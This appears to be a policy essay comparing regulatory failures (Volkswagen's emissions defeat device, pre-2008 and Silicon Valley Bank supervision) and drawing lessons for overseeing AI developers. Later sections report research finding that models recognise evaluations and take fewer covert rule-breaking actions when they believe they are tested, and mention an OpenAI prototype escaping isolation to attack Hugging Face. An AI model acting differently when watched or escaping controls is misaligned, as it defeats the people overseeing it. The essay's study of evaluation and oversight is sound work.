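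European authorities could have read their exemption as strictly as the EPA read its own, without needing a new ban. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice, interpreting the original 2007 wording, ruled that software was a defeat device if it kept emission controls fully effective only between 15°C and 33°C. The court also ruled that engine protection could not justify a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

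### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers. It hired West Virginia University to test diesel cars sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter. The contract was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

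West Virginia University had the expertise because of an earlier enforcement case. In 1998 six truck engine makers settled with the US government, which had accused them of using defeat devices. The companies then paid the university to help develop a mobile system for measuring exhaust on the road.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

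| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the US limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 | Just over a third of the limit |
| Another maker's car with urea injection | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

The report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both high-emitting vehicles were Volkswagens.

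These results did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. Hills raised the third car's emissions too, and the second Volkswagen met the limit on flat motorways with cruise control on. Thompson and colleagues also warned against generalising from three cars. But the two Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test easily, and their engines were already warm during the road tests, which should have lowered emissions. The third car met the limit in most conditions, which showed that a diesel could comply.

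### How American regulators got an admission

The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) asked Volkswagen to explain. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen was hiding software that recognised the official test by the published sequence of speeds that every car follows in it. Outside the test, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

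Volkswagen employees spent more than a year blaming innocent technical faults. During that time the company also updated the software in its customers' cars. It told regulators that the update would improve emissions, but the new version was better at detecting tests. This was partly because it checked the angle of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on laboratory rollers.

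The regulators kept asking more specific questions and tested the cars themselves. They could also withhold the certificates that Volkswagen needed to sell new models. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted using the device only once it was clear that the agencies would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation. The admission came on 3 September 2015. Two weeks later the agencies announced the case, which covered roughly 482,000 cars, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. That autumn CARB (2015) used driving patterns that differed from the official test and found the same behaviour in two larger models.

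In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. The total was $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars in the case, though much of the money went to owners and environmental projects. The penalties alone were about $7,300 per car.

American enforcement had still failed for years before that. Volkswagen's first American models with the device dated from 2009, and the EPA certified them based on false information from the company. A rule that FindLaw reproduces allowed the EPA to test any car for a defeat device in normal driving conditions. But the EPA did not announce that it would add such checks to its compliance programmes until 25 September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

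The American disclosure rule did not stop Volkswagen from lying, but it made the lies easier to punish. The company had to describe its emission controls when it applied for a certificate, and prosecutors could treat false descriptions as fraud. Défense Terre notes that American law penalises failing to disclose such a device more heavily than using one.

### What European authorities did with similar evidence

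European officials had evidence of high road emissions well before the Americans tested their three cars. The Commission's Joint Research Centre was already working with portable instruments in 2007. Weiss, Bonnel and colleagues (2011) reported tests of 12 diesel and petrol vehicles in *Analyzing on-road emissions of light-duty vehicles*. A year later the centre's *Will Euro 6 reduce the NOx emissions of new diesel cars?* warned that diesels seemed to exceed the limits substantially on the road, and that the stricter standard due in 2014 might not solve the problem.

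This research did not identify Volkswagen as a cheat. The Joint Research Centre did not disclose the brands it had tested until later, and the Dutch research institute TNO (2016) acknowledged that it had always published its road results without makes and models. But a national authority could have asked the researchers for the names or repeated the tests. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) combined data from 15 European and American diesels and found that the worst emitted about 25 times its limit. This did not lead any European authority to uncover the defeat device either.

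The European Parliament set up an inquiry after the scandal. Its final report, summarised in the Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017), found maladministration by the Commission and national governments, which had known for more than a decade that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. According to L24, a Lithuanian news site, national authorities had performed only the standard approval tests, and none had looked for defeat devices. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, who co-wrote the report, said that the legal ban was clear and blamed "undue delays in decision-making, negligence and maladministration", EUbusiness reported.

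Governments remained reluctant to act after the admission. According to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work, the inquiry concluded that member states had broken EU law and had neither ordered recalls nor withdrawn approvals. The finding on recalls is slightly too harsh, because Germany had ordered Volkswagen to recall about 2.4 million cars in October 2015. But in December 2016 the Commission began legal proceedings against seven governments over penalties. It accused the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania of never writing the required penalties into national law, and Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom of not applying theirs to Volkswagen.

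German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in June 2018. The penalty itself was €5 million, the legal maximum, and the remaining €995 million recovered the company's gain. By the deterrence condition, such a fine would deter a company only if its chance of having to pay exceeded 99.5 percent (995/1,000). Germany's cap was therefore a design flaw, though the 2007 regulation already required member states to set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties.

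### How much the law's design explains

Two features of European law made weak enforcement more likely. First, a manufacturer could apply to any of 28 national authorities, and approval from one was valid throughout the EU. An authority that questioned manufacturers closely risked losing their business to another country, and the Commission suggested that manufacturers shopped around for easy approval. Second, authorities often approved the cars of their own country's manufacturers, as Germany did for Volkswagen and Italy for Fiat.

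In 2016 German officials reported that one Fiat model reduced its emission controls after about 22 minutes, while the official test lasted about 20. Fiat denied cheating, and the Italian authorities, who had approved the car, defended it. Germany could complain to Italy and the European Commission, but even a regulator willing to act could not withdraw another country's approval.

The other feature was an approval test done only in a laboratory. European trucks are a useful comparison because the same governments regulated them, but trucks had to meet limits in road tests with portable instruments several years before cars did. The ICCT (2017) reported that new trucks, unlike new diesel cars, did not systematically exceed their limits on the road. The trucks emitted about 210 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, less than half the roughly 500 milligrams from diesel cars, which have much smaller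 engines. Truck makers may also have been more careful after the American settlements of 1998, but the difference is large enough to suggest that road testing mattered.

Europe later changed both the test and the enforcement powers. From September 2017, new car models had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. An approval regulation adopted in 2018 and applied from September 2020 lets the Commission test cars already on sale, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. It also requires national authorities to check a minimum number of cars each year. Newly approved diesels became much cleaner on the road, but the test, the legal powers and the political attention all changed within a few years, so we cannot tell from the improvement which change mattered most.

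Some of this did not need new powers. *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing* (Clairotte, 2018) reports that the Centre was testing cars in 2017 to support EU market surveillance. The Centre could have done this earlier if governments had wanted it to.

Non-enforcement explains most of the difference in how Europe and the United States treated Volkswagen. American regulators, like European ones, relied on a laboratory test, and Volkswagen fooled them for years. Once they had road-test results from three cars, they investigated until the company confessed. European authorities had a similar ban, the power to refuse approval and earlier evidence, but did not investigate. Fragmented approval partly explains their inaction, and Europe's weaker disclosure rules and penalties partly explain the gap in punishment.

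The design of the rules explains more of the wider problem of diesel cars that passed the laboratory test but polluted heavily on the road. Many of these cars had no defeat device as blatant as Volkswagen's. They would have stayed on sale even if the authorities had caught every outright cheat, unless the authorities had also read the engine-protection exemption strictly. The truck results suggest that introducing a road test earlier would have achieved more.

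Political choice contributed to both failures. Diesels made up about half of new car sales in Europe and a tiny share in the United States, so strict enforcement would have hurt European governments and manufacturers far more. In October 2015, weeks after the scandal broke, EU governments agreed to let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit in the first road tests. American officials may also have found it easier to punish a foreign company, though the 1998 settlements included Caterpillar and Cummins, two large American firms.

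### Testing AI models

AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, when they thought they were being tested.

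Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but a model can learn to cheat during training without anyone intending it. A ban on defeat devices for AI might therefore fail for the same reason as the federal hacking act if prosecutors had to prove the developer's intent. A rule about how a model behaves in use would not require that proof.

Enforcing such a rule requires the equivalent of a road test. Volkswagen's software could detect the official test because every car followed the same published sequence, and CARB found the software in more car models by varying that sequence. AI evaluators can likewise keep their tests secret, change them often and make them resemble real work. They can also examine records of what a model did for actual users, when it had fewer cues that it was being tested.

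Records of real use matter more for AI than for cars because AI misbehaviour may be rare. A car with a defeat device pollutes too much on almost every trip, so testing three cars was enough to raise suspicion. If an AI agent did something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, evaluators would have to examine about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Normally, only the developer has that many records.

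The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without its permission, because anyone could drive one with instruments attached. Outsiders can test a public AI model in a similar way, but they need the developer's permission to see internal models or private records, which OpenAI gave after the Hugging Face break-in. A law could instead let a public body choose the evaluators and the records they examine.

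Evaluators' findings must also reach somebody who can act on them. CARB could refuse to certify Volkswagen's next models, and it threatened to do so. The EU has avoided one of its mistakes with cars by making the AI Office, not 27 national authorities, responsible for the most capable AI models, so developers cannot choose a lenient regulator. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, as was the Joint Research Centre, and nobody looked for defeat devices in response to the Centre's road tests. An AI law could require the regulator to publish a response within a fixed time whenever an evaluator reports that a model behaves worse in use than in tests.

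## Banking and mortgage supervision before the 2008 crisis

Before 2008, American banks could choose their supervisor, much as European car makers could choose which national authority approved their cars. The bank supervisors also left strong powers unused, so design mismatch and non-enforcement occurred together. An official inquiry tried to work out how much each had contributed.

### From mortgages to a crisis

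In the early 2000s, American lenders made millions of risky mortgages, often without checking whether the borrowers could repay. They sold many of these loans to Wall Street firms, which pooled them and sold investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. Rating agencies, which the sellers paid, gave many of the securities their top grade. The insurer AIG promised to cover losses on some of them without setting money aside.

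The firms that held the securities had little capital to absorb losses. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, the five biggest investment banks had by one measure as much as $40 of assets for every $1 of capital. At that ratio, a firm fails if its assets lose more than 2.5 percent of their value, while a firm at 10 to 1 could survive a loss of almost 10 percent.

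When house prices fell and borrowers defaulted, firms stopped lending to one another because they could not tell who would fail next. Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the government eventually committed more than $180 billion to AIG.

### The mortgage rules that came in 2008

In 1994 Congress told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to ban mortgage practices that it found unfair or deceptive. The power covered every lender, including the many that no federal agency supervised. The Fed first used it in 2001, to adopt narrow rules on expensive loans. Its staff expected the rules to cover up to 38 percent of subprime loans, those made to people with weak credit. Lenders adjusted their interest rates and fees to stay just below the rules' thresholds, and the rules covered about 1 percent.

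The Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008, a year after the subprime market had collapsed. The rules barred lenders from making high-priced loans without considering whether the borrower could repay, and required them to verify the borrower's income. The Fed issued them under the 1994 act, so it could have adopted them years earlier without new authority from Congress. Few of the cases in AI or elsewhere offer such direct evidence of non-enforcement.

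Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, doubted that it could police so many small lenders. That is a reasonable worry about inspections but a weaker reason not to write a rule, because state attorneys general could also have enforced it, and large firms would have hesitated to buy loans that plainly broke it.

The Fed's inaction is the main example behind the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's best-known finding, which rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it." The commission also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have made the investment banks hold more capital, that the New York Fed and others could have restrained Citigroup, and that regulators could have stopped the trade in bad mortgages.

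The commission added that regulators who lacked authority could have asked for it. One did in 1998, when Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked publicly whether private derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury Secretary, the SEC chair and Greenspan all objected, and Congress temporarily barred Born's agency from acting.

### How the law encouraged leniency

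A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether a mortgage security defaults. In 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded ("over-the-counter") derivatives from oversight by both federal market regulators and overrode state gambling laws that might have applied. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called this a key turning point on the way to the crisis. The resulting regulatory gap was a design mismatch, but it was also a political choice, because Congress acted after a public argument about the risks.

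The statute weakened enforcement elsewhere by leaving supervisors without information. No agency collected full records of these contracts, so even a diligent supervisor would have struggled to see which firms depended on one another. A month before Lehman collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what risks Lehman's roughly 900,000 derivatives contracts created.

Supervisors could still have asked more questions. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a small agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, also had authority over AIG's parent company because AIG owned a savings bank. The agency's former director told the inquiry that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its contracts insuring mortgage securities.

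The SEC had legal authority over the brokerage businesses of the five big investment banks but not over their parent companies, which it could supervise only with their consent. In 2004 the banks agreed to let it supervise each group as a whole, partly because European law would otherwise have subjected them to supervision there. In return, the SEC let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chair, ended the programme in September 2008 and said that voluntary regulation did not work, because firms could withdraw whenever they liked.

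Cox had an obvious reason to blame the programme's design, because the SEC's own inspector general found that staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its concentration in mortgage securities, and had not acted on them. Leaving the programme would have caused the firms trouble in Europe, so the SEC had more leverage than Cox suggested. But the programme depended on the firms' consent, which gave the SEC a constant reason to avoid confronting them.

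Banks could also change supervisors by changing their charter, or operating licence. Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in March 2007. That agency and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, were funded by fees from the firms they supervised. One savings bank, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the thrift agency's revenue. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission described the result as a "race to the weakest supervisor".

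In 2004 the Comptroller exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending. Three large banks soon moved more than $1 trillion of assets to national charters, which raised the Comptroller's budget by about 15 percent. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar later compared national banks in states with such laws to national banks in states without them. After the exemption, lending with prepayment penalties, which are fees for repaying early, increased more at the banks in states with the laws. The state laws had therefore been restraining national banks until a federal agency exempted them.

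These arrangements make it impossible to assign each cause a separate share of the blame. Doubling the thrift agency's staff would have left it just as dependent on Washington Mutual's fees, while ending banks' freedom to switch regulators might have made the existing staff stricter. Non-enforcement explains most of the failure on mortgages, where the Fed needed no one's consent and did not depend on lenders' fees. The law explains more of the failure on derivatives than non-enforcement does.

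### The dissenting accounts

Only the six Democrats on the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission endorsed its report. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports that three Republicans wrote a joint dissent and the fourth, Peter Wallison, wrote a separate one. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the split weakened the report's impact while regulators were writing rules for the reforms Congress had passed in 2010.

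The joint dissent, by Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, listed ten causes, including a worldwide glut of cheap credit, housing bubbles in several countries, and firms that had all made the same bet. They objected that American deregulation could not explain why Britain, Spain and Iceland, with different rules and regulators, also had housing bubbles or failing banks. They also pointed out that American firms with very different supervisors had failed.

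Their comparison is fair, since a harm that appears under many regulators is less likely to be the fault of any one of them. But different rules can share a weakness. Britain's regulator admitted in 2008 that it had supervised the failed lender Northern Rock badly, and some European banks lost money because they had bought American mortgage securities. Canada, which also had cheap credit, allowed much less subprime lending and had no major bank failure. Cheap credit was probably necessary for the crisis, but supervision influenced how much damage the crisis did.

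Wallison blamed government housing policy for the crisis. In his account, official targets for lending to poorer households led Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy and guarantee mortgages, to lower their standards, and private lenders followed. He counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages by 2008, about half of all American mortgages. If he is right, neither design mismatch nor non-enforcement is the main explanation, because the government was encouraging the risky lending.

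The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission tested the idea that housing policy caused the crisis. Among borrowers with similarly low credit scores, 6.2 percent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's loans were seriously behind on payments at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3 percent of the loans that other firms had turned into securities. The commission also found that the two companies had followed Wall Street into risky lending, mainly to regain market share and satisfy investors. Wallison's total of risky loans depends on a broad definition that includes many loans with fairly low default rates. Housing policy may have made the bubble bigger, but it does not explain why the worst loans came from other firms.

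### Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 corrected several of the design faults. It abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, brought most derivatives under regulation and gave the power over mortgage practices to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tests whether supervisors had also become more willing to act.

The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, almost as much as its $16 billion of capital. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. They were expected to take out another $100 billion the next day, when regulators closed the bank.

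The Fed's review of its own supervision, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, came out seven weeks later. It found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. In late 2021, supervisors had criticised its plans for handling a sudden loss of deposits, and in the summer of 2022 they had criticised its management. They then spent more than seven months preparing a formal agreement to make the bank fix its problems, and had not finished when it collapsed. For three years in a row, examiners had also seen weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but had not issued a formal finding.

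Supervisors could have issued that finding or finished that agreement without more staff or a new statute. The review is more credible because it is an admission against the Fed's interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, independently reached a similar conclusion. However, Barr had only taken the job in July 2022 and wanted stricter rules, so he had less reason to protect his predecessors' policies.

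Barr's review also blamed those policies. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the toughest standards, and the Fed then loosened its rules further than the law required. Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have fallen about 9 percent short of the cash and easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. As before 2008, looser rules coincided with hesitant supervision. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

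A 1991 law was supposed to reduce this dependence on supervisors' willingness to act by requiring them to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. It did not help, because accounting rules left the losses on those long-term bonds out of the official capital figure that triggers intervention.

In April 2026 the Fed and two other bank supervisors revised their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, and excluded generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the earlier guidance treated novelty and complexity as reasons for more caution. The agencies created this gap and can close it themselves. Their general duty to keep banks sound still applies, so an examiner could question a bank's use of AI agents today.

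### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on a different financial regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is a private organisation that polices American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA (2026) told Congress that it regulates about 3,300 firms and 634,000 individuals.

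Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Trump administration considered a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. By early December the United States still had no such body with legal authority over AI developers.

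Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, replied in September with *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), which accepts a narrow role for self-regulation, but only inside a larger system of public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart develop the point by noting that FINRA enforces federal securities laws as well as its own standards, and that the SEC approves its work. AI has no equivalent body of law for a private organisation to enforce. They also report the harsher view of Better Markets, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with SEC oversight, and expects an AI version without such an agency to be weaker still.

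FINRA's record gives Better Markets some support. In 2009 a committee of its board found that its examiners had missed chances to detect the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. But the SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite detailed warnings, so a government agency in FINRA's place would not necessarily have caught it.

The history of the SEC's powers is more useful for designing an AI body. Congress originally gave brokers' organisations and stock exchanges more freedom to govern themselves. After gaps appeared, it gave the SEC much more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions in 1975, as the Cato Institute (2026) recounts. The SEC can now add or delete rules at any self-regulatory body it supervises. Brokers generally have to join FINRA to deal with the public, whereas investment banks could leave the SEC's 2004 programme. The first stage of Hassabis's plan is closer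 to the 2004 programme than to FINRA, so the plan's success would depend on how soon Congress made membership compulsory.

The body could come to depend on funding from the companies it oversees, as the thrift agency did. If five frontier developers paid equal shares of its budget, each would supply 20 percent, a larger share than Washington Mutual contributed to its supervisor. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests instead a levy on companies that sell computing power. These companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, so each developer would have less leverage over the body. He also suggests that independent board members outnumber those from industry, and that a government supervisor be able to write a rule itself if the body fails to.

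Thomas notes that enforcement is the least developed part of the proposals so far. His own version would audit how models are trained and test those that developers use only internally, so it might have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face, which a check before release would have missed. He expects developers to support enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. Experience before 2008 suggests that they will not always do so, because a firm that reports a rival may draw attention to itself when most of the industry relies on the same risky practice.

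Another borrowed idea is the automatic trigger. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI policy, like banking policy before 2008, does too little to turn a discovered risk into action, or to notice risks building up across several companies at once. Modern capital rules require more capital from banks with riskier assets. Mehta proposes a comparable score for an AI model:

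score = C × A × R,

where C is the effective computing power used to train it, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, with A and R on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score would bring tighter isolation and more independent audits without anyone having to pick a fight with the developer.

The OpenAI prototype shows how such a score could fail. OpenAI meant to cut its models off from the internet, so R would have been close to zero until they escaped. Protection based on the score would have been weakest when the danger was greatest. Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum value of R for very capable models. Choosing that minimum requires judgement, and developers would have a reason to argue for a low figure.

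### Resident examiners at Anthropic

Government examiners work inside large American banks all year. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, now had a comparable position in its offices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compared them to bank examiners but admitted that the parallel was imperfect.

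The largest difference is in what the two groups can do about a problem.

| | Federal bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of their access | Statute | Agreement with the company |
| What they cannot see | Very little | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
| If staff lie to them | Prosecutors can bring criminal charges | METR can say so publicly |
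| If they find a serious danger | Their agency can order changes, impose fines, remove executives or have the bank closed | METR can warn Anthropic and publish |
| Publishing what they find | Normally illegal | Allowed, except for narrow redactions |

A bank cannot choose which of an agency's examiners it gets, or end an examination because it dislikes them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR as an evaluator. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and that big banks get whole teams. Hiring would fix the staffing shortage, but even a hundred METR employees would have no power to stop a training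 run.

Some of that power could come without a statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. They propose contracts that would let an outsider halt a developer's work. Such a contract would go well beyond METR's present terms. It would also need protection against cancellation, or a developer could end it as soon as the outsider tried to halt the work.

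METR has already used its right to publish to release *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a public report on the pace of research inside a single company. Bank examiners could not have produced a public report like this. According to Reuters, METR can publicly question any redaction Anthropic requires without revealing what was withheld. Readers still cannot judge for themselves whether the missing passage mattered.

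Secrecy is easier to justify in banking, because publishing a bank's unresolved problems could start a run. But it also kept customers and investors from learning about the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank, so they could not press the bank to fix its problems while its supervisors were still drafting their agreement.
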